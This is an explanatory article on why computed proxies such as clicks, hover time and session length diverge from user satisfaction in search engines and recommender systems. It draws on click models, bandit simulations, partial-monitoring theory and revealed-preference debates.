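# The gap between computed proxies and human satisfaction in systems that learn from recorded behaviour

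## What is a proxy for satisfaction, and where does the gap open?

Search engines, video sites and chatbots adjust themselves to the people who use them. The aim is usually to leave those people satisfied, but satisfaction is a state of a person that no computer can observe. A computer can record behaviour, such as a click, a rating or the number of seconds a page stayed open. Engineers therefore choose a proxy, which is a number they can compute from such records and use in place of the outcome they care about.

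The system then runs in a loop. A person acts, and the software logs the action, computes the proxy from the log, and changes what it shows next to raise the proxy. A recommender system (software that chooses which items to show a person, usually by predicting how the person will respond) runs this loop for films, songs, news or products. A search engine runs it for web pages. Web search is a good first example because the actions are few and simple.

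In an internal presentation, later an exhibit in the US government's antitrust case against the company, Google staff explain that Google logs what people do on the results page and that its scoring teams extract patterns from the log. They treat the traditional list of ten links as an implicit question to the user, "Which result is best?", and the click as the answer. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), in its ruling on remedies in that case, lists some of what the company keeps: which link a person clicked, how long they hovered over a link, whether and how quickly they clicked back, and how long they stayed on the results page. Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits* reproduces a 2016 company slide with the explanation that when a document gets a positive reaction, "we figure it is good".

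### The click as a measure of success

A very simple proxy is the share of searches in which the person clicks on the first result. Zobel, Vázquez-Abad and Lin (2022) use it to introduce the problem in *When proxy-driven learning is no better than random*. The proxy is reasonable in that someone who clicks the top link probably saw something there that looked right, but a person can click the first result and be dissatisfied, or be satisfied without clicking it.

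Suppose a person searches for the boiling point of ethanol, and the summary under the first link gives it as 78 °C. The person reads it and leaves without clicking, so the search counts as a failure under the proxy. Search researchers use the term "good abandonment" for searches that end without a click because the results page has already met the person's need. *Why Don't You Click* (2021) cites a study of search logs which found that a large share of no-click searches were good abandonment, especially on phones.

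The opposite error is a click that ends in disappointment. *The Anatomy of Relevance* (2015) explains that people can judge a result only by its snippet, the few lines of text under the link, so their clicks depend on how relevant the page looks. A page with a promising title but little useful content will still get clicks.

*Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (Hwang, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often each error occurs. At Microsoft, trained judges reviewed logs and video recordings of complete search sessions and marked 6,904 queries as successful or not. Of the 1,895 queries without a click, 53.2% had succeeded. Of the 5,009 with a click, 6.5% had failed. The team deliberately oversampled sessions that are hard to interpret, so these are not rates for ordinary traffic. The judges also inferred success without asking the searcher. Still, in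 this sample a click was much better evidence of success than the absence of a click was of failure.

As many as 68% of US Google searches in the first four months of 2026 ended without a click through to a website, according to a SparkToro analysis cited by UCLA Anderson Review. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that Google places on many results pages, account for part of this. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) measured their effect in a two-week field experiment in which 1,065 participants installed a browser extension that hid the overviews for a randomly chosen group. On searches that triggered an overview, people who saw it clicked through to outside sites 0.38 times per search, compared with 0.61 for people who did not. The share of searches without such a click was 72% with the overview and 54% without it. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews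 on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), a later summary of the same experiment, reports a 39.8% fall in clicks.

Yet in a survey at the end, the two groups reported the same satisfaction with their searching. A proxy based on clicks would have shown a steep decline in satisfaction. The survey asked about search in general, and overviews appeared in only about 42% of queries, so it could easily have missed a small change per search. It seems less likely to have missed a change as large as the clicks suggest.

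### Adding more signals

Zobel and colleagues note that mouse hovers, like clicks, correlate with satisfaction but are not equivalent to it. Recording hovers as well as clicks could let the proxy give credit for some searches without a click, because a pointer resting on a summary suggests that someone is reading it. But a person may pause over a summary because it is useful, because it is confusing, or because they were interrupted.

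*From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compares scores computed from behaviour with users' own ratings. It uses 6,589 searches from a commercial search engine in which the user rated the AI overview on a five-point scale. Scores from a simple rule about clicks and reworded queries had a correlation of 0.18 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A rule about reading time reached 0.29. The best method, a language model trained to interpret each action using the query and the text on the page, reached 0.46, which accounts for roughly a fifth of the variation in the ratings.

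The gap opens partly because the same action can indicate either satisfaction or dissatisfaction. In older search research, spending more than thirty seconds on a linked page counted as a good sign. Wang and colleagues note that when an AI overview sits above the links, the same thirty seconds may mean that the overview left the question unanswered, or that it made the person curious to read on. Google's designers had a similar problem with information cards that need an extra tap to open fully. In the presentation, they complain that users cannot tell what the tap will bring, so the tap reveals little about what users wanted.

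The extra signals help, though less than one might expect. The model that Hwang and colleagues built uses reading time, scrolling and reworded queries, and it reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.75. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a method gets right, so guessing scores 0.5.) Their published counts imply that the simple rule "a click is a success, no click is a failure" would score about 0.78 on the same queries. The extra signals help among searches with no click, where the simple rule labels every search a failure and the model scores 0.68.

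In some settings, clicks alone reflect satisfaction fairly well. *Towards Effective Research-Paper Recommender Systems and User Modeling based on Mind Maps* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.78 between click-through rate and users' ratings in a recommender of academic papers. The two measures led to different conclusions in only two comparisons, one of them about how the recommendations were labelled. Perhaps this is because researchers can tell fairly well from a title what a paper contains.

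### What the proxy stands for

Engagement is the recorded use of a product, including clicks, likes, replies, watch time and session length. Anyone who treats engagement as evidence of what people want is relying on revealed preference, which is preference inferred from what a person does. Stated preference is what a person says they want when asked.

*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reviews questionnaires and recorded behaviour and concludes that questionnaires represent satisfaction more accurately, while behaviour is easier to collect in bulk. Getting people to answer is difficult. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes a news recommender whose builders wanted surveys partly to learn about "passive" users. They cut each topic to a single question and still got very few replies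 to their weekly survey. A survey answer is also a proxy, since it is a recorded number that stands in for a state of mind, but it is usually closer to satisfaction than behaviour is.

How closely a proxy tracks satisfaction depends on which kind of satisfaction one means. Someone who searches late at night for the cause of a persistent cough may feel relieved when the top result suggests a cold, which is momentary liking. By morning, after reading more, the person may think the page was shallow, which is a considered judgement. Whether the search led to a doctor's appointment in time affects longer-term well-being. A thumbs-up given at midnight records the relief at best, and a questionnaire the next day might capture the judgement, but neither measures the person's health a year later.

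Search researchers mostly treat satisfaction as a user's considered judgement over a short period. Wang and colleagues, for instance, follow earlier work in defining it as the user's perceived fulfilment of an information need. To measure satisfaction over a longer period, companies often count how frequently people come back. Hwang and colleagues compared their success measure with sessions per user in twelve live experiments. The two measures moved in the same direction in seven experiments and in opposite directions in one, while four were inconclusive. But a return visit is also a form of engagement. The person with the cough may search again the next night because the first search didn't help. Hwang and colleagues accept that agreement between the two measures does not prove that either one identifies satisfaction.

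*From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, a 2020 paper on recommender systems, approaches the same problem through construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. One check it proposes is whether the behaviour available on a platform is sufficient to capture the concept at all. If only clicks are recorded, the paper advises scepticism about any measure of "value" built from them.

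### Where the information drops out

A learning system can leave out what matters either from its features, which are its descriptions of items and people, or from its objective, which is the number it is built to raise. The two failures look alike from outside the system but have different causes.

Zobel and colleagues illustrate a loss in the features with a film service that classifies films by genre, such as drama, comedy and thriller, but doesn't record their country. One viewer likes only films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia, and every genre includes some of them. The viewer clicks on exactly the films they like, so the clicks accurately show their taste, but the service can't learn the preference because nothing in its description of a film corresponds to it. In the ethanol search, the loss is in the objective. The engine may have described the query and the page well, but it scores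 the search as a failure only because the proxy counts clicks.

Zobel and colleagues call both cases representational incompleteness. They argue that computers hold literal representations, such as "clicked = 1" or "category = drama", that leave out reasons and context. Using simulated film viewers, they show that a system built on such records can do no better than random choice while its own metrics look good.

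Yan and Cheng (2026), in *When Optimization Meets Human Intent*, divide the path more finely. Their review covers diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and they use the name "Human-Proxy Gap" for the mismatch between what a person wants and the objective an algorithm optimises. In their account something can go missing at each of these stages:

| Stage | In an image generator | In web search |
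|---|---|---|
| Expressing intent | The user types a short prompt | The user types a few words |
| Making it machine-readable | "My taste" becomes attributes such as style or realism | The visit becomes a query, a click and some durations |
| Building the proxy | A model trained on human judgements scores each image | A rule or model turns the record into a success score |
| Combining objectives | Visual appeal is weighed against fidelity to the prompt | Relevance is weighed against quality and freshness |

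The search column extends their scheme, which deals only with images. The stage of combining objectives is easy to miss in the click example. Designers often fix the weights in advance, but people's priorities change as they use the system. Yan and Cheng describe a user who at first wants the picture to match the prompt and then, after seeing several candidates, cares more about variety. Each score may be sound by itself while the total is wrong for that user at that moment.

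Yan and Cheng also distinguish the gap from prediction error. A model can perfectly predict the wrong target. A search engine that predicted every click would correctly predict no click from the person who finds the boiling point of ethanol in the summary. Training it to maximise clicks would favour pages whose summaries leave out the answer, and better prediction would make it better at finding those pages. The framework is conceptual. It suggests where to look for the causes of the gap but does not rank them, because Yan and Cheng do not measure how much is lost at each stage.

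### How this differs from bias in the data

Most discussion of flawed data in machine learning concerns samples that leave out some people, labels that are wrong, or entries that are missing. For example, a search company might have logs only from desktop computers, a fault might attach clicks to the wrong link, or a server might lose a day of records. In each case a correct value exists, and somebody could in principle obtain it.

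The log of the ethanol search has no error to correct, since the person did not click and the log records no click. Even if we sampled every searcher in the country and checked each entry by hand, the log would not show whether the person left satisfied.

Studies of recommender systems often assume that P(click on *a*) = μ(*a*), where μ(*a*) is the probability that a person likes an item from category *a*. By the law of large numbers, the observed click rate approaches the true probability of a click as records accumulate. If the assumption is false, that probability differs from μ(*a*), and more data of the same kind won't correct the error.

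The distinction is somewhat less clear than Zobel and colleagues make it. They acknowledge that fairness research already warns that a convenient indicator can misrepresent an outcome, as when discharge from hospital stands in for recovery. They also accept that developers can repair any particular omission once they know about it. If developers add a country field to the film catalogue, the system can learn the viewer's preference, and in hindsight the omission looks much like missing data. But an empty cell is visible in a table, while nothing in the table reveals a column that nobody thought to create. Zobel and colleagues argue that some such column will always be absent.

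## Can a system fail while its own measure reports success?

Zobel and colleagues built a mathematical model of a film service with a single viewer to see how much damage a missing column can do. The service has 100 categories of film, numbered 0 to 99. In each round it picks 20 categories and lists one new film from each. The viewer clicks on some, and the service uses the clicks to pick the next 20 categories. The design comes from *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019), where the viewer's interests also shift in response to the films shown. Zobel and colleagues keep the viewer's tastes fixed, which makes it easier to tell where an error comes from.

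The service chooses with a bandit algorithm, a learning method that repeatedly picks among options and sees a reward only for those it picked. For each category *a* it keeps a score:

θ(*a*) = (clicks on films from *a*) ÷ (number of times the service has shown *a*)

In most rounds the service exploits what it has learned by showing the 20 categories with the highest scores. In the other rounds it explores by showing 20 categories at random. Without exploration, a category that scored poorly at first might never be shown again, but too much exploration wastes rounds on films the viewer clearly dislikes. In the best bandit algorithms, the number of poor choices grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. A service can achieve this by making the probability of exploring in round *t* proportional to 1/*t*.

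### When clicks equal liking

In the control case, the viewer clicks on a film exactly when they like it. The viewer likes 75% of the films in categories 0 to 49 and 50% of the films in the rest. The best possible list therefore takes all its categories from the first half and contains 20 × 0.75 = 15 liked films on average, compared with 12.5 for a random list. Zobel and colleagues report an average of 14.95 in a simulation of 1,000 rounds. They add that many real users would not wait that long for good recommendations.

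They got the same figure with UCB (upper confidence bound), a widely used family of bandit algorithms that explores without random rounds. UCB adds a bonus to each category's average and shows the categories with the highest totals. Jiang and colleagues use a bonus of √(2 log *f*(*t*) / *T*(*a*)), where *T*(*a*) is the number of times the service has shown category *a* and *f*(*t*) = 1 + *t* log² *t*. The bonus is large for rarely shown categories and shrinks as evidence accumulates. So both algorithms learn well as long as the score is based on a correct interpretation of clicks.

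### A viewer who clicks until something fits

The next viewer likes every film in one category and nothing else, but doesn't know what the category is called. Zobel and colleagues give the example of foreign-language dark romantic mini-series. This viewer starts at the top of the list, clicks on each film to see what it is, and stops at the first one they like. If the list contains no such film, they click on all 20. The service still counts every click as a sign of liking.

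At first, every category that the service has shown has a perfect score of 1, because the viewer clicked on everything. The liked category still has its starting score of 0, so only exploration can bring it up. If the service explores with a fixed probability *e*, the chance of this in any round is *e* × 20/100. The average wait is then *A*/(*e* × *ℓ*) rounds, where *A* is the number of categories and *ℓ* is the length of the list. With *e* = 0.1 this comes to 100/(0.1 × 20) = 50 rounds. By then the viewer has clicked through 49 lists, or 980 films, without liking any of them, and the service has recorded the highest possible reward every time. (UCB would be quicker. The version that Jiang and colleagues describe gives priority to categories it has never shown, so it would get through all 100 in five lists.)

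What happens next depends on the number of the liked category. Suppose it is number 5 and lists always run in order of category number. Films from categories 0 to 4 come first and get a click every time, so those categories keep their perfect scores, as does number 5. Categories with higher numbers come after the film at which the viewer stops, so their scores fall. The service ends up counting six clicks per list, although the viewer likes only one of the films. The viewer is still getting what they want, since no list could contain more than one category they like, but they have to click past five other films first.

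If the liked category is number 90, the 90 categories before it keep perfect scores permanently. That leaves 91 categories tied at 1 for a list of 20, and in the mathematical proof the service breaks ties by taking the lowest numbers. Once it has shown any 20 of the lower-numbered categories, the service leaves number 90 out of every list it builds from its scores. The viewer clicks on all 20 films in such a list, likes none, and comes back for another 20. The service counts 20 clicks per list, the maximum, while true satisfaction falls towards 0 as the service explores less and less. A random list would include number 90 one time in five.

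The long-run averages per list are as follows:

| Viewer | Clicks counted by the service | Liked films in the learner's list | Liked films in a random list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 15 | 15 | 12.5 |
| Likes only category 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Likes only category 90 | 20 | close to 0 | 0.2 |
| Likes parts of categories 3, 26, 45 and 77 | 5.92 | 0.88 | 0.59 |

The same reasoning applies to any single favourite category. If ties are broken by category number, viewers whose favourite is among categories 0 to 19 eventually always get it, and the rest never do. If favourites are spread evenly over the categories, the rest make up 80% of viewers, and the average is 0.2 liked films per list, the same as for random lists.

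### How much depends on the order of the list

Zobel and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome would differ if the service shuffled its lists. Some of the other films would then appear below the one the viewer likes and get no click. Their categories' scores would drop below 1 and could never return to 1, because the average would include a failure. Only the liked category would keep a score of 1, and it would eventually stay in the list permanently.

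The rule for breaking ties also matters. The published pseudocode picks at random among tied categories, unlike the proof. With 91 categories tied, category 90 would then appear in 20 of every 91 lists, or 22%. This is hardly better than chance, but it is not near zero. UCB should give a similar result, because its bonus favours whichever tied category it has shown least. But Zobel and colleagues report that satisfaction also falls towards zero under UCB, so their implementation may differ from the standard one.

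Suppose a company shuffles its service's lists, finds that category 90 has the best score, and starts putting it first. The viewer now clicks once and stops, so clicks per list fall from 20 to 1 while satisfaction rises from 0 to 1. If the company compared the two designs by counting clicks, it would keep the worse one.

The last row of the table comes from a simulation of a viewer with less extreme tastes. This viewer likes 88% of the films in category 3, 62% in category 26, 54% in category 45 and 92% in category 77, and again clicks down the list until they find one they like. According to the analysis by Zobel and colleagues, category 3 stays in the list because its number is low, while the other three drop out. The viewer therefore finds a film they like in 88% of lists, compared with 99.8% if the list included all four categories.

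According to the paper, a random recommender would do better for this viewer too, because it would keep including categories 26, 45 and 77. But it would include each of them, and category 3, only one time in five. The expected number of liked films in a random list is 0.2 × (0.88 + 0.62 + 0.54 + 0.92) = 0.2 × 2.96, or about 0.59. The chance of at least one is lower, about 0.48, since some lists contain several. The learner's 0.88 is higher than both, so it has learned something useful about this viewer, even though its click count overstates satisfaction almost sevenfold.

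### A taste that no label records

The other main experiment concerns the viewer who wants films from Spain, Mexico or Colombia. This time the clicks are accurate and the problem lies in the labels. At the start, half the films in every category come from those countries.

The service also chooses differently, filling each of the 20 places by a lottery in which a category's chance is proportional to its clicks so far plus a small starting value. A category that happens to get more clicks early will therefore appear more often. Zobel and colleagues compare this learner with a recommender that ignores clicks and draws categories at random.

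In the first version, the service replaces only the films that the viewer has clicked on, and half of the replacements are again from the right countries. Films that the viewer passed over stay in the catalogue, so they make up a growing share of every category. Random lists deplete the categories evenly. The learner keeps returning to the categories where it got clicks, which are the ones it has depleted most, so it collects clicks more slowly. Zobel and colleagues compare the process to a predator eating up its prey. In their simplified formula, each click lowers a category's share of liked films by 0.01, starting from 0.5, so a category yields about 50 clicks before it runs out. Both recommenders would therefore end up with about 5,000 clicks, but the learner would take longer to get there.

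In the second version, the viewer gives each film a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the service replaces all 20 films after every round. The share of liked films in each category stayed close to one half, and both recommenders found about 10 liked films per list. The lottery-based learner did slightly worse than random overall, though it did better at times. UCB did about as well as random.

These results are weaker evidence about learning than they seem. When every category has the same share of liked films, a film's category gives no information about whether it will be liked, so no method of choosing among categories could do much better than random. If the share were 70% in half of the categories and 30% in the others, random lists would still average 10 liked films, but a learner could approach 14. Real genres probably differ in this way, since some countries make more thrillers than others.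 A learner would then recover part of the taste without having a label for it.

The experiment also supports only part of the claim that failure is invisible. Clicks here correctly count liked films, so in the first version the service would see them disappear. But it couldn't see that a list chosen by country could have contained 20 liked films. A company that doesn't know a 100% click rate was possible may consider 50% respectable.

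The model also has only one viewer. On a service with many viewers, people who like Mexican films would tend to click on the same titles. Collaborative filtering, which recommends what people with similar records have liked, could use that overlap even if nobody had recorded the films' countries.

### Models of people reading down a list

Zobel and colleagues write that the service has no way to learn that order matters to the viewer who clicks down the list. That is true of their service, but search engineers had been dealing with the problem for more than a decade. They use click models, which describe statistically how people move through a list and when they click, to infer from the clicks what people thought of each item.

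The position-based model multiplies two probabilities:

P(click on item *d* at position *k*) = P(the person looks at position *k*) × P(the person finds *d* attractive)

An item near the bottom can then get few clicks without the model rating it as unattractive. Under the cascade model, the person instead reads from the top, clicks the first result that looks worthwhile, and leaves. If *r*ᵢ is the probability that the result at position *i* looks worthwhile, the probability of a click there is *r*ᵢ × (1 − *r*₁) × … × (1 − *r*ᵢ₋₁), because the person must first reject every result above it.

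Craswell, Zoeter and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested the cascade model by reordering results on a major search engine and recording how clicks changed. The model explained the effect of position better than the alternatives, at least near the top of the page. *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics* (2013) points out that from the fourth result down, the cascade model predicted clicks worse than a model with no position effect.

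The cascade model allows only one click per list, so it can't describe a viewer who clicks on 20 films. A Yahoo model, presented in *A Dynamic Bayesian Network Click Model for Web Search Ranking* (Chapelle and Zhang, 2009), comes much closer. It gives each result two probabilities: that a person finds the link attractive, and that the page satisfies them after they click. An unsatisfied person may carry on down the list. In the simplest version, people continue until they are satisfied, so the last click marks the result that satisfied them. Engineers can then estimate a result's satisfaction rate by dividing the number of times it got the last click by its total clicks.

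This rule would solve the case of category 90. Whenever that category is in the list, it gets the last click, so its satisfaction rate is 100%. Category 12 gets plenty of clicks, but its rate drops whenever the viewer clicks on something after it. When category 90 is absent, the rule wrongly credits the category of whichever film comes twentieth. But that category loses its perfect record when it next appears higher up the list or together with category 90.

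Chapelle and Zhang give a real example of the same kind of inference. When people in the UK searched for "myspace", they clicked www.myspace.com in 97% of the searches where it ranked first, but in only 11% of those where it ranked second, below the site's UK version. Two models used only the searches where it wasn't first to predict its click rate in first place. A model that considered only position predicted 21%. Chapelle and Zhang's model, which took account of how good the result above had been, predicted 95%.

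The data also suggest that real people are less persistent than the simulated viewer. The model fitted best when an unsatisfied person had a 90% chance of going on to the next result. Such a person would click on about nine films in a list of 20 bad ones, so the service would no longer record a perfect score.

Engineers still have to choose the right click model. *DCM Bandits* (Katariya, Kveton and colleagues, 2016) presents a bandit algorithm for people who click on several results until they are satisfied. The algorithm assumes that the chance of a click ending the search depends on the result's position in the list, not on the result itself. It therefore learns only which results attract clicks, and it ignores everything below the last click. For the viewer who likes category 90, it would record a click on every film it considered, so all 100 categories would keep perfect scores and it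 would choose among them arbitrarily. The algorithm worked well in the paper's tests even when the data broke some of its assumptions, but it depends most on the assumption about position, which this viewer breaks.

Newer software makes it easy to compare such models on a large scale. Hager, Zoeter and de Rijke (2025) implemented ten of them in one library, *CLAX*, and trained models on more than a billion sessions from the Chinese search engine Baidu in about two hours on a single graphics processor. They note that neural-network versions of the position-based model are common in industry. A large company is therefore unlikely to treat raw clicks as liking the way the simulated service does.

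People's behaviour also varies from one product to another. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) studied a site where customers look for professionals to hire, and calls the literal cascade model "easy to refute" there. Some customers left without contacting anyone or reaching the end of the list, some contacted several professionals, and a few scrolled back up. Film services often arrange titles in carousels (rows that scroll sideways). Researchers adapted the cascade model to carousels by assuming that people read down the row headings until one interests them, then read along that row. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) reports that eye-tracking results do not match this assumption. So a click model that works for web search could mislead a film service, and the designers might not find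 out from the clicks.

### When success and failure leave the same record

Once the film service has settled on categories 0 to 19, the viewer clicks on all 20 films in every list it shows from those categories. Someone who clicked on every film because they loved all 20 categories would produce exactly the same log, so no click model can tell the two people apart from those lists, however many there are. The evidence that distinguishes them is in the exploratory lists, where the clicks stop at category 90, and these lists become rarer as the service's confidence increases.

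Statisticians call this a problem of identifiability. *Conditionally Identifiable Latent-Environment Modeling for Out-of-Distribution Recommendation* (2026) makes the general point for recommender systems that if two models predict the same distribution of interactions, even infinite data can't show which is right. *Unidentified and Confounded* (2025) describes a case that closely resembles the fixed list. It studies models that predict clicks by adding a relevance score to a position score. If an item has only ever appeared in one position, raising its relevance score by any amount and lowering the position score by the same amount leaves the predictions unchanged. Moving items between positions removes the ambiguity, just as shuffling helps the film service.

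Variation can't always show why people click on some results more than others, though. *Rethinking Click Models in Light of Carousel Interfaces* (2025) compares people who often don't look at the lower results with people who look at every result but trust the higher ones more. These behaviours can lead to mathematically equivalent click models.

A good fit to clicks can hide poor results until someone brings in another kind of evidence. *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024) tested standard corrections for the effect of position on clicks, using search data from Baidu. The corrections reliably improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve the ranking of results as judged by experts. A random ordering of the test documents also scored higher on the expert judgements than any of the models in the dataset's original experiments, which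 led the team to suspect faults in those experiments. The expert judgements are a proxy too, but nobody could have noticed either problem without them.

A branch of mathematics called partial monitoring deals with learners that never see their own losses. It asks what a learner can achieve with a given feedback channel, meaning the kinds of record through which it can learn anything about a person's response. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2018), in *Cleaning up the neighborhood*, completed a classification of all such problems with finitely many actions and outcomes. They measure failure by regret, which is the learner's total loss minus the loss from the best single action in hindsight. After *n* rounds, the regret of the best possible algorithm falls into one of four classes:

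| Class | Regret grows like | Rough size after a million rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | √*n* | 1,000 |
| Hard | *n*^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | *n* | 1,000,000 |

(The sizes leave out constants and logarithmic factors.) In the easy and hard classes, the average loss per round approaches that of the best single action, but no algorithm can achieve this in the hopeless class. The simplest hopeless problem is a spam filter that never finds out whether it sorted a message correctly. Whatever rule the filter follows, it will get at least half the messages wrong on average for some sequence of messages, even though giving the same answer every time would have got them all right.

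By this standard, the problem of the viewer who clicks down the list can be solved, because the clicks contain the answer if the service varies its lists and interprets the stopping point correctly. Searches that end without a click are a better example of a hopeless problem. Even with longer logs and better algorithms, an engine that records only clicks can't learn from these searches which summaries are good, because satisfied people and people who gave up leave the same record.

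The theory assumes that the learner has, from the start, a correct account of how its losses and feedback depend on what people want. The film service does not, because its designers gave it a false account of what a click means. Designers with a correct account can work out in advance whether a problem is hopeless and, if it is, look for another source of information.

Lattimore and Szepesvári show how much this can help by giving the spam filter a third option, "don't know", which carries a fixed penalty and reveals whether the message was spam. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and above 0 but no more than 0.5 for "don't know", the problem changes from hopeless to easy. Above 0.5, the problem is hard, but the filter can still learn. For a search engine, the equivalent might be to ask people occasionally whether they found what they wanted, though this would cause some annoyance.

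## Why does what people do not show what satisfies them?

Any account of the gap between behaviour and satisfaction has to explain why behaviour is not enough, because there are good reasons to trust revealed preference over stated preference. A search engine that asks people whether they found what they wanted will get some careless answers, since people give up nothing by answering. Choices take time or money. Someone who watches a two-hour film gives up two hours, and someone who renews a subscription pays for it. People also stop using products they dislike.

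### Revealed preference and its critics

The idea that choices reveal preferences comes from economics. Economists used to explain purchases by the utility, or satisfaction, that goods gave people, but nobody could measure utility directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed a theory of consumer behaviour that didn't rely on it. If someone buys a basket of apples when they could have afforded a basket of pears, the economist records a preference for the apples, and then checks only whether the person's choices are consistent.

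Researchers can learn a great deal from people's choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that used 110 million Google Maps trips to work out how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16–24%. Driving suits this method because few people lack the self-control to leave a road when they intended to.

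The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen criticised the theory in several papers, including *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) and *Rational Fools* (1977). In the 1977 paper, he objects that economists use a single ranking of options to represent what is good for a person, what the person thinks is right, and what the person does, all at once. He concludes, in a passage reproduced in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006), that anyone with no use for these distinctions "must be a bit of a fool". If economists assume that whatever people choose serves their own interests, then everyone is selfish by definition, which Sen calls "definitional egoism". That leaves no room for commitment, such as sitting through a dull school concert out of duty.

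In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen goes further and argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims or values. Suppose a guest takes a slice of cake when two are left but declines when there is only one. The choices look inconsistent until we learn that the guest thinks it rude to take the last slice.

A study of Netflix shows the assumption in use. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, modelled the choices of two million US users among about 7,000 titles. In their model, a user watches one title a day or none, choosing whichever option has the highest utility, and a recommendation adds a bonus to a title's utility. The team then estimated how much less people would watch with a simpler recommender:

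| Replacement for the current recommender | Fall in viewing |
|---|---|
| Random titles | 16% |
| The same popular titles for everyone | 12% |
| Matrix factorisation, which Netflix used about ten years earlier | 4% |

(Matrix factorisation predicts a person's tastes from patterns in many people's viewing.)

These figures measure the value of recommendations by the viewing they add. According to the model, recommending a title to an average user triples the chance that they will watch it. Some of that increase surely comes from people finding films they enjoy, but some may come from people settling for whatever is at the top of the page, and the utility bonus includes both. Zielnicki and colleagues argue that the amount and variety of viewing correlate strongly with long-term satisfaction and with how long people keep subscribing, but they decline to make precise claims about the value to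 users.

Netflix is also a fairly weak case for the argument from cost. Once people have paid for their subscription, another episode takes time but no more money. The choice that costs money is whether to keep subscribing, and it gives little information about which evenings were well spent.

### Two selves in one user

The simulated viewer in the previous section clicked on film after film to find a good one. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, consider people who keep going after they have stopped wanting to. They compare such a person to a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest was hoping someone would move it out of reach.

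Their model has a platform that shows a user one item after another, such as posts or videos. The company only wants to make the user happy, so any failure comes from misreading behaviour and not from greed. Two selves share control of the user. The impulsive self reacts to the current item, and if the item appeals to it, the user goes straight on to the next one. If not, the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it allows for what the impulsive self is likely to do. Four quantities determine the outcome:

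- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it is still interested.
- *W* is the value of what the user could have done elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the reflective self is interested, the user gains *v* − *W* per item on average, and this phase lasts an average of 1/(1 − *q*) items. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of them costs the user *W*, because they get nothing from it and give up whatever else they could have been doing. Adding the phases together gives:

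Expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

Expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the first formula gives a negative number, the reflective self decides not to open the app, and both quantities are zero.

Suppose that *v* = 2, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8, and that the company makes its content steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items per session | Utility per session |
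|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

Someone watching only the session lengths would see them double and then suddenly drop to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only *p* varies, the value that produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero utility.

The example also weakens the argument that people leave products they dislike. When *p* is 0.8, the user gets only a fifth of the utility they would get from content with no moreishness, but they have no reason to quit, since a utility of 1 is still better than the 0 they would get by leaving. Their continued use shows only that they are better off with the product than without it, even if the product could be much better.

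### What session length leaves out

Better content can also make sessions longer. Starting again from *p* = 0, suppose the company finds videos that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising *q* from 0.8 to 0.9. Sessions grow from 5 items to 10, and utility rises from 5 to 10. Raising *p* to 5/6 instead would have produced the same session length but zero utility.

The formula for session length doesn't include *v*, the value of an item. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.8, raising *v* from 2 to 3 would double utility from 5 to 10 but leave sessions at five items. An engineer who measured only session length would conclude that the improvement had no effect.

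Looking at the length of every session instead of the average doesn't help. Because the two phases are independent, swapping the values of *p* and *q* leaves the whole distribution of session lengths unchanged. When *v* = 4 and *W* = 1, for example, the user's utility is 14 if *q* is 0.8 and *p* is 0.5, but 2 if *q* is 0.5 and *p* is 0.8. The average session is six items in both cases, and the company could not tell from any amount of session-length data which kind of content it has.

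Other records of behaviour can help show what satisfies people. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so as content becomes more moreish, the people with the best alternatives stop opening it. The researchers therefore suggest that companies count how many people come as well as how long they stay. Others have used similar reasoning to build recommenders that try to separate the two selves.

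### When engagement and utility rise together

A host who keeps refilling the salad bowl is probably doing the guests a favour. In the model, engagement is a good guide to satisfaction if *p* is zero and every improvement the company can make to its content raises *q* and *v* together, because the longest sessions are then also the best ones.

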